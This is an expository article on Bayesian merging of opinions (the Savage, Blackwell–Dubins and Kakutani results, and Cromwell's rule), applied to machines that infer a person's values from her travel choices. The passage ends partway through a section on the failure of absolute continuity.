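# Merging of opinions and the values a prior settles for good

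## How a Bayesian learner infers values, and what it means for a prior to wash out

Bayesian inference is a method for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. A learner, which may be a person or a machine, starts with rival hypotheses and a probability for each. These starting probabilities are called the *prior*. A fixed rule combines the prior with the evidence to produce new probabilities, called the *posterior*. The rule does not dictate the prior, so two learners can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, which critics have long held against the method. The standard reply is that enough shared evidence tends to make the posteriors nearly the same, whatever the priors were (within limits). When this happens, the prior has "washed out".

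The reply has a practical use in designing machines that infer what people value from their choices or ratings. Such a machine needs a prior over possible values. Nobody knows the right one, so engineers often pick one that is easy to compute with. This does little harm if the prior washes out. It washes out quickly for some questions about values but never for others, and on those the machine keeps acting on a guess someone made before any feedback arrived.

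### From a choice to a probability

A hypothesis about a person's values usually takes the form of a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The Bayesian version gives a probability for every candidate reward function instead of a single best guess. It needs a prior over reward functions and, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, a model of how behaviour depends on reward. This *feedback model* gives the probability of each thing the person might do or answer if a particular reward function were the true one. The *likelihood* of a reward function is the probability that the model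 gives, under that reward function, to the feedback actually received.

Suppose a machine books journeys for a woman called Ruth and works with two hypotheses. Under "speed", a fast, expensive train is worth 2 to her and a slow, cheap bus is worth 1. Under "thrift", the train is worth 0 and the bus 1. The machine offers both and she takes the train. If people never wavered or slipped, that one choice would rule out thrift. They do both, so the usual feedback model makes the better option more probable without making it certain:

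$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Statisticians call this logistic formula the Bradley–Terry rule. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, list a dozen works that use it to learn rewards from human comparisons, including well-known papers on training language models. In their setting the options are stretches of behaviour, and r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards along each stretch.

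The formula changes only slightly when the learner watches what a person does instead of asking for comparisons. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power cQ, where Q is the total reward the person can expect from taking the action and then acting as well as possible, and c represents confidence in the person's ability to choose well. At c = 0, every action is equally probable whatever the reward function, so the learner learns nothing from watching the person.

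A feedback model is an assumption, and changing it can reverse what a learner infers from an answer. Knox and colleagues describe two short scenes of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall when the scene ends. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Total reward is higher in the first scene because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash has not happened yet. The usual model is based on total reward, so it makes a preference for the first scene more probable. Their own model is based on how far the driving falls short of the best available decisions, and it makes a preference for the escape more probable. They suspect most readers would prefer the escape too.

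### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Once the machine has a feedback model, it can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for thrift. Ruth then takes the train, a choice with a likelihood of 0.73 if she values speed and 0.27 if she values thrift. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to 1. The products are about 0.146 and 0.215, so the posterior probability of speed is 0.146/0.361, or roughly 0.40.

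It is often easier to work with odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to the other's, because the rescaling then drops out:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)}$$

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*. Ruth's choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.73/0.27, about 2.7, in favour of speed. This turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into posterior odds of 0.68 to 1, which is the same probability of 0.40. If her choices are independent given her values, each further choice of the train multiplies the odds by 2.7, and each choice of the bus divides them by 2.7.

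Now put a second machine beside the first, with the opposite prior, and let both watch the same choices.

| Ruth's choices so far | Probability of speed, starting from 0.2 | Probability of speed, starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trains, 1 bus | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 7 trains, 3 buses | 0.93 | 0.995 |
| 15 trains, 5 buses | 0.9998 | 0.99999 |

The second machine's odds stay sixteen times the first's. The prior washes out because both sets of odds become so lopsided that a factor of sixteen hardly changes the probabilities.

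The machines share a feedback model, and each hypothesis is a single, fully specified reward function. Without these conditions, the same evidence can push two learners apart. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts and an election with four candidates, two from each party. Both experts learn who won the primaries. The first expert had thought the first party's nominee was the weaker of its two candidates, and lowers the probability that the party wins from 5/12 to 1/3. The second had thought the same nominee was the strongest of all four, and raises the probability from 7/12 to 2/3. Their likelihood ratios for the news are 0.7 and about 1.4. The hypothesis "the first party wins" covers two candidates, so its likelihood depends on how each expert had divided the probability between them, which makes the likelihood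 ratio depend partly on the prior. "Ruth cares about speed" would have the same problem, because it covers a great many reward functions.

### Where the hope of washing out comes from

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the argument its modern form in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He considers a learner who makes a long run of observations that are independent and identically distributed under each of two hypotheses. The likelihood ratio of the first hypothesis to the second for the whole run is the product of the ratios for each observation, so its logarithm is a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average term settles near its expected value. Savage shows that this expected value is positive when the first hypothesis is true, unless both hypotheses give the observations exactly the same probabilities. The odds in favour of the true hypothesis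 therefore grow roughly exponentially. For Ruth, the expected value is 0.46 per choice if speed is true, so the odds in favour of speed take about six choices on average to rise from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1.

Savage set aside "two banal exceptions", both of which are easy to see in the odds form. If the prior odds are zero, they stay at zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. If every likelihood ratio is one, the odds stay where the prior put them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an everyday version of the second exception: someone twice as confident in one possibility as in another should remain so after learning something that is true in both. Suppose the machine also has odds on whether Ruth would mind its passing her travel records to her employer. If whether she minds has no bearing on how she chooses between trains and buses, observing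 a million of her journeys would leave those odds unchanged.

A milder version of the problem arises when the ratios are close to one. If Ruth has a faint liking for aisle seats, worth 0.04 on the same scale, she will choose them 51 per cent of the time instead of 50. The expected gain per choice falls to 0.0002. It would then take nearly 14,000 choices to move the odds from 4 to 1 against the liking to 4 to 1 in its favour, compared with six for the question of speed or thrift.

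Savage grants that evidence makes people's opinions similar but not identical. He also grants that for any programme of observation fixed in advance, however long, some pairs of opinions will remain far apart at the end, though neither is extreme in any precise sense. For example, a machine that starts with odds of a billion to one against speed still gives speed a probability of only about 0.00002 after the fifteen trains and five buses in the table. With enough choices it would eventually favour speed, but twenty are far too few.

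Even so, Savage relied a good deal on convergence. In the 1959 lecture that opens Savage, Bartlett and colleagues' *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), he attributed whatever objectivity science has to the way differing opinions converge as evidence accumulates. Later philosophers took up this answer to the charge that Bayesian reasoning is too subjective, as Nielsen describes in *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019). They could also draw on a far more general theorem about the merging of opinions, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962.

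In 1963, Savage and two psychologists set out a more practical version, the principle of stable estimation. It specifies when a learner can replace their actual prior with a uniform one, which spreads probability evenly, and get nearly the same posterior. Roughly, the data must discriminate well between the hypotheses, and the actual prior must be neither very small in the region the data favour nor sharply peaked elsewhere. The weight of some standard priors can be expressed as a number of observations. Suppose two learners are estimating how often Ruth will choose the train. One expects 20 per cent and the other 80, and each prior is worth ten observations. After ten choices, seven of them trains, their estimates are 45 and 75 per cent. After 990 choices with the same share of trains, their estimates are 69.5 and 70.1 per cent.

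### Convenient priors

Work on inferring rewards often uses uniform priors. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) mentions uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors but assumes a uniform one. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also assumes a uniform prior, while noting that another prior could include knowledge of the task or the person. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends a uniform prior when one knows nothing about the reward except its range. The more common way of learning from comparisons has no explicit prior. Knox and colleagues describe it as looking for the reward function that makes the observed preferences most probable. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the same reward functions would also rank that one highest.

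Stable estimation is the natural defence of these choices. If the feedback discriminates sharply between reward functions, and a more careful prior would have been reasonably spread out, then the careful prior and the convenient one lead to almost the same posterior, and constructing the careful one is wasted effort. Whether the feedback discriminates this sharply depends on the questions people answer and on the feedback model, and it may do so for only some of a person's values.

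A uniform prior is also an opinion. Savage recalls an old puzzle about an urn that holds two balls, each either black or white. Someone who spreads probability evenly over the three possible contents (two white, two black, one of each) gives the mixed urn a probability of 1/3. Someone who spreads it evenly over the four possible results of drawing the two balls in order gives it 1/2. If they can repeatedly draw a ball and put it back, the difference soon stops mattering, because the first change of colour proves to both of them that the urn is mixed. If they can't draw, their probabilities stay at 1/3 and 1/2.

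## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem and what it guarantees

Savage's argument covers two hypotheses and observations that are independent and identically distributed under each. Much evidence about people does not meet these conditions. Ruth's choice today may depend on last week's journey, and a machine may have infinitely many hypotheses about her. Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem requires neither condition. It compares two learners' forecasts of what they will observe, and does not mention hypotheses.

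### What the theorem states

Two learners watch the same endless sequence of observations, x₁, x₂ and so on. Each starts with a probability for every event that the sequence could make true or false. "Ruth takes the train tomorrow" is one such event. So is "in the long run, Ruth takes the train on 73 per cent of her journeys", although no finite number of journeys can settle it. Call the learners' starting probabilities P and Q. After n observations, each learner takes what they have seen into account and has new probabilities for everything still to come. The theorem is about the distance between these two forecasts:

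$$d_n = \sup_A \, \bigl| P(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \bigr|$$

Here A ranges over all events about the observations after the nth, so the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two learners give to any such event. Statisticians call this the *total variation distance*. It is 0 when the forecasts are identical and 1 when one learner is certain of an event that the other considers impossible.

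The two machines that watch Ruth choose between trains and buses are a simple example. In the long run, she will take the train for 73 per cent of her journeys if she values speed and 27 per cent if she values thrift. The machines disagree most about which of these shares will occur, so the distance between their forecasts equals the difference between the probabilities they assign to her valuing speed. This distance starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.32 after three trains and one bus, 0.06 after seven trains and three buses, and 0.0002 after fifteen trains and five buses.

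The theorem has one condition. Q must be *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, which means that every event to which P gives probability zero also has probability zero under Q. The two learners may differ enormously about how probable things are, but P must leave open whatever Q leaves open. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open-source project in computational economics, gives the result in this form:

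$$\text{If } Q \ll P, \text{ then } d_n \to 0 \text{ with } Q\text{-probability } 1.$$

"With Q-probability 1", or "Q-almost surely", means that Q gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which the distance does not tend to zero. Such sequences can exist, but the learner with probabilities Q is certain that none of them will occur.

The condition and the guarantee both run in one direction, as an exercise in the same lecture shows. Two learners watch tosses of a coin without knowing its chance of heads. The narrow learner spreads probability evenly over chances below one half and gives none to the rest, while the broad learner spreads it evenly from 0 to 1. The broad learner leaves open everything that the narrow one does, so the theorem applies with the narrow learner as Q, and the narrow learner is certain that the two of them will merge. The broad learner gives this a probability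 of one half. The distance goes to 0 if the coin favours tails, but it goes to 1 if the coin favours heads, because the narrow learner can never assign any probability to chances above one half. QuantEcon simulated 40 coins picked at random from the broad prior, and after 3,000 tosses every distance was within 0.0034 of 0 or 1.

When the condition holds in both directions, both learners are certain that their opinions will merge. Q can also stand for the real process behind the data. In that case, a learner who gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the real process will almost surely end up forecasting that process correctly.

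### The proof

QuantEcon's proof tracks a ratio, Zₙ, which is the probability that Q gave in advance to the first n observations divided by the probability that P gave to them. Zₙ is a likelihood ratio between two learners, each of whom averages over all their hypotheses. It can settle at a fixed value, whereas the ratio between two rival hypotheses grows or shrinks without limit. Suppose Q is the machine that starts with a probability of 0.2 for speed, and P is the one that starts with 0.8. If Ruth values speed, both machines come to predict her choices as the speed hypothesis does, and Zₙ settles at 0.2/0.8, or one quarter.

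The ratio is a *martingale* under P's probabilities, which means that its expected next value always equals its present value. Suppose Q gives heads a probability of 1/9 on the first toss of a coin, and P gives it 8/9. The ratio starts at 1. Heads would take it to 1/8 and tails would take it to 8, so its expected value according to P is 8/9 × 1/8 + 1/9 × 8, which is 1. The expected value also equals the present value at every later step, whatever the learners believe.

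A martingale that cannot fall below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Call this limit Z∞. Because Q ≪ P, anyone who knows P and Z∞ can recover all of Q's starting probabilities. For any event A,

$$Q(A) = E_P[\, Z_\infty \mathbf{1}_A \,]$$

where the expectation uses P's probabilities and counts Z∞ only on the sequences where A occurs. Now let A be the event that Z∞ is zero. The right-hand side is then zero, so Q gives this event probability zero. According to Q, then, the ratio almost surely settles at a finite number above zero. Once it has settled, new data hardly move it, which means that the learners are giving nearly the same probability to each observation that arrives. Agreement about the whole future takes more work.

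After n observations, Q's forecast gives each possible future Z∞/Zₙ times the weight that P's forecast gives it. The total variation distance is half the average amount by which this factor departs from 1:

$$d_n = \frac{E_P\bigl[\, |Z_\infty - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_1, \dots, x_n \bigr]}{2 Z_n}$$

The denominator approaches 2Z∞, which is above zero, so the proof is complete if the numerator goes to zero.

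The convergence of Zₙ to Z∞ does not by itself make the expected gap between them vanish, because Z∞ might be enormous on futures that P considers very unlikely, and those few futures could keep the average gap large. The proof therefore splits Z∞ into the part up to a cap M and the excess above it. The capped part lies between 0 and M, so its contribution to the expected gap goes to zero. The excess contributes at most twice its expected value given the data so far, and this bound tends to 2 × max(Z∞ − M, 0). The argument works for every cap, and since Z∞ is finite, a large enough cap leaves no excess. The numerator therefore goes to zero with P-probability 1, and also with Q-probability 1 because Q ≪ P.

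The distance need not fall at every step, and in some cases the learners should expect the next observation to increase it. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes. P gives each of them probability 0.2, while Q gives them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. The learners then find out whether the outcome is one of the first two. If it is, the distance rises to 0.5, and if not, it falls to 0.17. The expected distance after this observation is 0.23 by Q's probabilities and 0.30 by P's. The distance falls to zero when they learn the outcome itself.

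### The same conclusion from bets

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, call the original proof elegant but unintuitive and offer another that needs little more than the law of large numbers. It uses the idea that two people who disagree can always find a bet that both expect to win. Suppose Mara is sure that a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, and Tom is sure that the chance is 0.5. On each toss, Tom pays Mara $9 for heads and Mara pays Tom $11 for tails. Mara expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1 dollar per toss, and Tom expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1 dollar.

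If they bet on every toss for ever, each is certain of winning a dollar a toss in the long run and considers the other's success impossible. One of them therefore assigns probability 1 to an event to which the other assigns probability 0, and absolute continuity rules this out. Miller and Sanchirico extend the argument to disagreements that come and go, and to bets that take different lengths of time to settle. If two learners disagree by more than some fixed amount infinitely often, absolute continuity must fail. They take this as a reason to doubt how widely the theorem applies, because absolute continuity requires the learners to agree beforehand about the long-run result of every such series of bets.

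Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, uses betting to prove a version of the theorem that does not assume absolute continuity. A gambler starts with one unit of money against each of two forecasters and trades at the prices their forecasts imply. Whenever the forecasts are far apart, the gambler buys from each forecaster a contract that pays most on the futures the other forecaster considers more likely. Each round of contracts multiplies the geometric mean of the gambler's two fortunes by at least a fixed factor above 1, whatever happens. So either the forecasts merge or the gambler's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, and Vovk regards that forecaster as discredited.

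### Two learners and one coin

QuantEcon illustrates the theorem with two learners who have Beta priors for a coin's chance of heads. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works as if the learner had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. The probability of heads on the next toss is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new toss adds one to *a* if it lands heads or to *b* if it lands tails. The sceptic has a Beta(1, 8) prior and starts with a probability of 1/9 for heads, while the optimist has a Beta(8, 1) prior and starts with 8/9. Both priors give some probability to every range of chances between 0 and 1, so absolute continuity holds in both directions.

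In the lecture's simulation, they see 600 tosses of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, and 64.3 per cent land heads. By the end, the sceptic's probability for heads on the next toss is 0.635 and the optimist's is 0.647, a gap of 7/609, or about 0.011. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future falls much less, from 0.99 to 0.23.

The two numbers differ so much because the distance depends on how much the learners' posteriors overlap. The long-run share of heads will match the coin's chance of heads, so any disagreement about that chance is a disagreement about the future. In this model the distance between the forecasts equals the distance between the two posteriors for the chance of heads. After 600 tosses each posterior is a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The centres are 0.011 apart, more than half a standard deviation, so a good deal of each curve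 lies outside the other. As the number of tosses n grows, the gap between the centres shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the width of the curves in proportion to 1/√n. The distance depends on the gap relative to the width, so it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

| Tosses of a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads | Gap between forecasts of the next toss | Average distance between forecasts of the whole future |
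|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

For large n, the average distance is close to 5.85/√n, so it takes about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01. The gap between the forecasts of the next toss falls to 0.01 in 691 tosses. The two machines watching Ruth merge far faster than the learners here because they have only two hypotheses to separate, so the distance between them falls exponentially.

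The theorem gives no rate of merging. Vovk considers this a big disadvantage of both the original result and his own, which are "merely asymptotic". He notes that more precise results exist, but only for forecasts of the next observation. QuantEcon shows that, in general, the average distance under Q is half the average gap between Zₙ and Z∞ under P. The learners therefore merge as fast as the likelihood ratio between them settles, and that speed varies from problem to problem.

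The theorem does not apply to the simulated coin. Both learners spread their probability smoothly over all the chances between 0 and 1, so each gives probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 0.65. But a coin with exactly that chance almost surely produces a sequence with that share. The learners still merge because, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posteriors from different smooth priors approach the same bell curve in well-behaved models like this one.

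### Why some paths are slow

To test a case that the theorem does cover, QuantEcon drew 80 coins at random from the sceptic's prior and tossed each 2,000 times. After 500 tosses the average distance was 0.49, and only 14 per cent of the paths had a distance below 0.30. After 2,000 tosses the average was 0.30, and 68 per cent of the paths were below that. The five slowest coins all had a chance of heads below 0.004.

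Such coins are common under the sceptic's prior but very rare under the optimist's, whose density at a chance p is 8p⁷, which is tiny when p is near zero. Suppose a coin lands heads twice in 2,000 tosses. The sceptic adds these two heads to the one in the prior and puts the chance of heads at 3/2009, or 0.15 per cent. The optimist adds them to eight and gets 10/2009, or 0.5 per cent. The difference hardly matters for a bet on the next toss, but the optimist's estimate of the long-run share of heads is more than three times the sceptic's, and the distance between the learners is still about 0.86. They remain this far apart because the 2,000 tosses contain only two heads to set against the optimist's eight imaginary ones.

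None of this conflicts with the theorem, which guarantees only that the distance eventually goes to zero. But it limits what anyone can conclude from the size of a data set. The same number of observations can nearly eliminate the disagreement between two learners or leave most of it in place, depending on the truth and how much prior probability each learner gave to the region around it.

### Strong and weak merging

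The distance in the theorem covers every future event, including events that depend on the infinite future. Economists call its convergence to zero *strong merging*. Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, extended Blackwell and Dubins's work to other senses of merging. In *weak merging*, the learners need only come to agree about any fixed number of future observations, such as the next ten. Miller and Sanchirico describe it as agreement about the next observation alone, which is equivalent. Strong merging implies weak merging, so absolute continuity is enough for both, as *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) explains.

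Weak merging can happen without strong merging. In one of QuantEcon's examples, two learners expect a stream of noisy measurements with a standard deviation of 1. One is sure that every measurement has a mean of 0. The other is sure that the mth measurement has a mean of 2/√m, which is 2 for the first, 0.2 for the hundredth and 0.02 for the ten-thousandth. Their forecasts of the next measurement become almost the same. After 100 measurements the distance between those forecasts is about 0.08, and it goes on falling. Yet the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 1 at every stage. No single measurement tells them apart, but the tiny differences add up over an infinite number of measurements until someone who saw them all could say for certain which learner was right. If the means shrink faster, as 2/m, the differences no longer add up to enough, and the learners merge strongly.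 Their distance over the whole future is then 0.08 after 100 measurements. (A theorem of Kakutani's from 1948 gives the exact dividing line for examples of this kind.)

In a 1993 paper, Kalai and Lehrer applied the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to a question in game theory. In an infinitely repeated game, each player has beliefs about how the others will play, updates them after every round, and chooses the best response to them. Kalai and Lehrer asked whether such players would reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. They took Q to be the actual course of play and P to be a player's beliefs. As Miller and Sanchirico explain, the theorem's condition then requires that players give probability zero only to events that have probability zero under the strategies in use. If it holds, every player's forecasts eventually become accurate. Players who respond optimally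 to accurate forecasts are close to an equilibrium.

Weak merging is often enough for this purpose. A player who cares less about distant payoffs than about near ones loses little by misjudging the remote future, as long as forecasts for the next stretch of play are right. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky gave another reason to study weak merging, as *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) notes. It is closely connected with tests of calibration, which check whether events that a forecaster calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. In *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), Lehrer and Smorodinsky weakened the requirement further. Their almost weak merging allows forecasts to go wrong occasionally, provided that the share of such occasions shrinks to zero, and it can occur without absolute continuity.

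### A learner and a coin of fixed bias

The difference between strong and weak merging matters even in the simplest learning problem. Let Q now give the coin a fixed 0.65 chance of heads, and let P be the optimist. As the tosses come in, the optimist's probability for heads on the next toss approaches 0.65, and the forecasts for the next ten or thousand tosses also approach the true probabilities, so P merges weakly with Q. P never merges strongly with Q, because Q gives probability 1 to a long-run share of heads of exactly 0.65, while the optimist's smooth posterior gives every exact share probability zero, however narrow the curve becomes. The distance between the optimist's forecast for all future tosses and the truth therefore stays at 1, however many tosses have been observed.

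The sceptic is in the same position. The two learners merge strongly with each other, since both end up with nearly the same narrow curve around 0.65. But neither merges strongly with the coin, because neither curve puts any weight on exactly 0.65.

A learner who gave a probability of even one in a million to a chance of exactly 0.65 would merge strongly with this coin. QuantEcon shows that when observations are independent and identically distributed and different parameter values give them different probabilities, the truth is absolutely continuous with respect to the learner's forecasts exactly when the prior gives positive probability to the true value. A prior over a finite list of hypotheses meets this condition if the truth is on the list. Ruth's two machines meet it if either the speed or the thrift hypothesis describes her correctly. A uniform or Gaussian prior over a continuous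 range of rewards does not meet it.

For most decisions the loss is small. The learner's probabilities continue to differ from the coin's only for events that no finite number of tosses can settle, and a machine that has to predict Ruth's next thousand choices doesn't need those events' probabilities. But a continuous prior doesn't meet the theorem's condition, so proving that a learner with such a prior will find the truth requires a different theorem.

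### Forecasts and hidden quantities

Such a learner usually wants to find the hidden quantity itself, such as the coin's bias or a person's reward function. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses a coin to distinguish this aim from merging. One result, which goes back to Joseph Doob, is that the learners' posteriors will concentrate on the coin's actual bias. It requires the bias to be *identifiable*, meaning that different biases give the data different probabilities. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is about future tosses. Under its condition, learners come to agree on the probability that more than half of the remaining tosses will be heads, or that the long-run share of heads will be one half. The theorem does not require identifiability, because its conclusion is not about the bias.

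With a coin the two results are easy to confuse, because anyone who can forecast the long-run share of heads has in effect found the bias. Some other hidden quantities don't affect the observations at all. Suppose that whether Ruth would mind a machine passing her travel records to her employer has no bearing on how she travels. Two machines that differ only in how probable they think it is that she minds will make identical forecasts of her journeys from the first day. Absolute continuity holds in both directions, and the distance between the forecasts is zero at every stage, so these machines satisfy the theorem as completely as any two learners could. But their disagreement about whether she minds never shrinks, and if her employer asks for the records, one machine may send them while the other refuses.

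## Zero priors, Cromwell's rule and the failure of absolute continuity

Ruth's two machines met the merging theorem's condition and still disagreed, because her journeys provided no evidence about the question in dispute. Learners can also fail to meet the condition, usually because one gives zero probability to something that the other considers possible and that may be true.

### Zero and almost zero

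Evidence can overcome a tiny prior, but no number of observations can overcome a prior of zero. Suppose a machine starts with odds of one to a million on a hypothesis. If every observation is twice as probable under the hypothesis as under its rival, about 20 observations bring the odds to even. If each is only 1.01 times as probable, it takes about 1,390.

The number of observations needed to reach even odds grows with the logarithm of the initial odds against a hypothesis, so even a very small prior can be overcome fairly quickly. If Ruth values speed, a machine that starts at a million to one against it needs about 30 of her choices, on average, to reach even odds. At a billion to one it needs about 45, and at a trillion to one about 60. With a prior of zero, the odds against are infinite, and no finite number of choices is enough. A prior of 1 has the same effect, since it leaves zero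 for every alternative.

A machine with a zero in the wrong place does not grind to a halt, which makes the mistake hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry rule gives every choice some probability whatever Ruth values, so she can never do anything that the remaining hypotheses rule out. The machine treats surprising choices as slips and divides its probability among the hypotheses it has. QuantEcon mentions a learner in this position. Nature draws each observation from a mixture of two distributions, but the learner believes that all the observations come from just one of them. The learner's forecasts stay wrong for ever, and the posterior concentrates on whichever distribution is closer to the mixture. (The measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation in favour of the truth.)

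The same thing can happen with speed and thrift. Suppose Ruth takes the train on 60 per cent of her journeys, for reasons that neither hypothesis covers. The logarithm of the odds in favour of speed rises by an average of 0.2 per choice. After a hundred choices, the machine assigns a probability close to 1 to the hypothesis that she values speed. It therefore predicts that she will take the train 73 per cent of the time, and further observations at the 60 per cent rate will not correct this.

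The British statistician Dennis Lindley gave the standard advice against such zeros and named it Cromwell's rule. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, citing Lindley's book *Understanding Uncertainty*, says that one should never give an event probability 1 unless logic can show it to be true, or probability 0 unless logic can show it to be false. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell asked the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

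Lindley's own example, in *Making Decisions*, is the possibility that the moon is made of green cheese, for which he recommends leaving a little probability, perhaps one in a million. If the probability were zero, an army of astronauts could return with samples of the cheese and it would not change. If it starts at one in a million, and each sample is a thousand times more probable if the moon is cheese than if it is rock, two independent samples bring the odds to even.

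### Learners whom no finite record can refute

When the theorem's condition fails, a learner may never see an event they had considered impossible. In an example from QuantEcon, two learners watch the same coin, one certain that its chance of heads is 0.30 and the other that it is 0.75. Both give positive probability to every finite sequence of heads and tails, so neither ever sees anything they had ruled out. But neither can learn anything from the tosses, and their forecasts of the next one stay 0.45 apart forever. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 1 at every stage, because one is sure that the long-run share of heads will be 0.30 and the other is sure that it will be 0.75.

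Two distributions are *mutually singular* if some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. These learners' distributions are mutually singular, even though the learners agree about which finite records are possible. QuantEcon calls this agreement *local* absolute continuity. The merging theorem requires the stronger condition of full absolute continuity, which also covers events that no finite record can settle.

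The Japanese mathematician Shizuo Kakutani worked out in 1948 how different two learners must be for this to happen. His theorem covers learners who treat the observations as independent and have a fixed forecast for each one. The forecasts can vary from one observation to the next, but nothing the learners see changes them. For the mth observation, let pₘ and qₘ be the two learners' probability densities. Their *Hellinger affinity* is

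$$\rho_m = \int \sqrt{p_m(x)\, q_m(x)}\; dx$$

The affinity between two forecasts is 1 if they are identical, less than 1 if they differ, and 0 if they have no possible outcome in common. Suppose the learners agree about which outcomes are possible for each single observation. Kakutani's *dichotomy* then allows only two cases. If the product of all the affinities is above zero, the learners are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and they merge. If the product is zero, they are mutually singular, and the distance between them is 1 at every stage.

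The proof uses the same likelihood ratio Zₙ as the proof of the merging theorem, but tracks the expected value of its square root under P, which equals ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ. If this product falls to zero, the ratio tends to zero with P-probability 1, so data generated according to P would refute Q completely in the limit. If the product stays above zero, the ratio converges to a limit with the same expected value, and Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Swapping P and Q in the argument shows that P is then also absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

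For the earlier stream of noisy measurements, where one learner expects a mean of 0 every time and the other expects a mean of μₘ for the mth, the formula becomes simple:

$$\rho_m = e^{-\mu_m^2/8}, \qquad \rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_n = e^{-(\mu_1^2 + \cdots + \mu_n^2)/8}$$

Whether the learners merge therefore depends on whether the squares of the gaps between their means have a finite sum.

| Gap between the means for the mth measurement | Product after 100 measurements | Product after 10,000 | Limit | Do the learners merge? |
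|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²² | less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | 0 | No |
| 2/√m | 0.075 | 0.0075 | 0 | No |
| 2/m | 0.442 | 0.439 | 0.439 | Yes |

Gaps of 2/√m shrink towards zero, but their squares, 4, 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, add up without limit. If the gaps are 2/m instead, their squares add up to only about 6.6. Someone who saw the entire infinite record and had to guess which learner's forecasts described its source would then still be wrong about one time in ten.

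A gap that never shrinks leads to singularity, however small it is. If Ruth chooses aisle seats 51 per cent of the time and a machine assigns probability 1 to her having no preference, the affinity between the true distribution and the machine's is 0.99995 per choice. The product of these affinities takes about 14,000 choices to halve, but it still goes to zero, so the two distributions over infinite sequences of choices are mutually singular. Yet the machine's forecast of her next choice is never more than one percentage point out. The theorem's condition fails as completely as it would if the machine were badly wrong about her, so we can't tell from the failure alone how much harm the mistake does.

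### What happens without absolute continuity

Absolute continuity also matters for learners who do revise their forecasts. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) call it "(essentially) necessary for merging" in *Merging and Testing Opinions*. They consider learners who see a sequence of zeros and ones, and they assume that P gives positive probability to every finite record. Under that assumption, if P's forecasts merge with Q's, Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. Nielsen and Stewart credit the first proof of this converse to a 1994 paper by Kalai and Lehrer.

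Suppose P gives probability 0 to an event A about the infinite sequence, and Q gives it 0.1. P's probability for A stays at 0 after every finite record. Like any Bayesian, Q is certain that their probability will converge to the right answer on a question that the evidence eventually settles. So Q gives probability 0.1 to A being true and their own probability for A rising towards 1 while P's stays at 0. In that case the distance between them tends to 1, so Q can't be certain of merging.

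Nielsen and Stewart generalise this into what they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. They keep a weaker condition, that the learners share their evidence, so that any finite record Q considers possible is also possible for P. A standard result in measure theory, the Lebesgue decomposition, then splits Q's probabilities into two parts:

$$Q = \delta\, Q_a + (1 - \delta)\, Q_s$$

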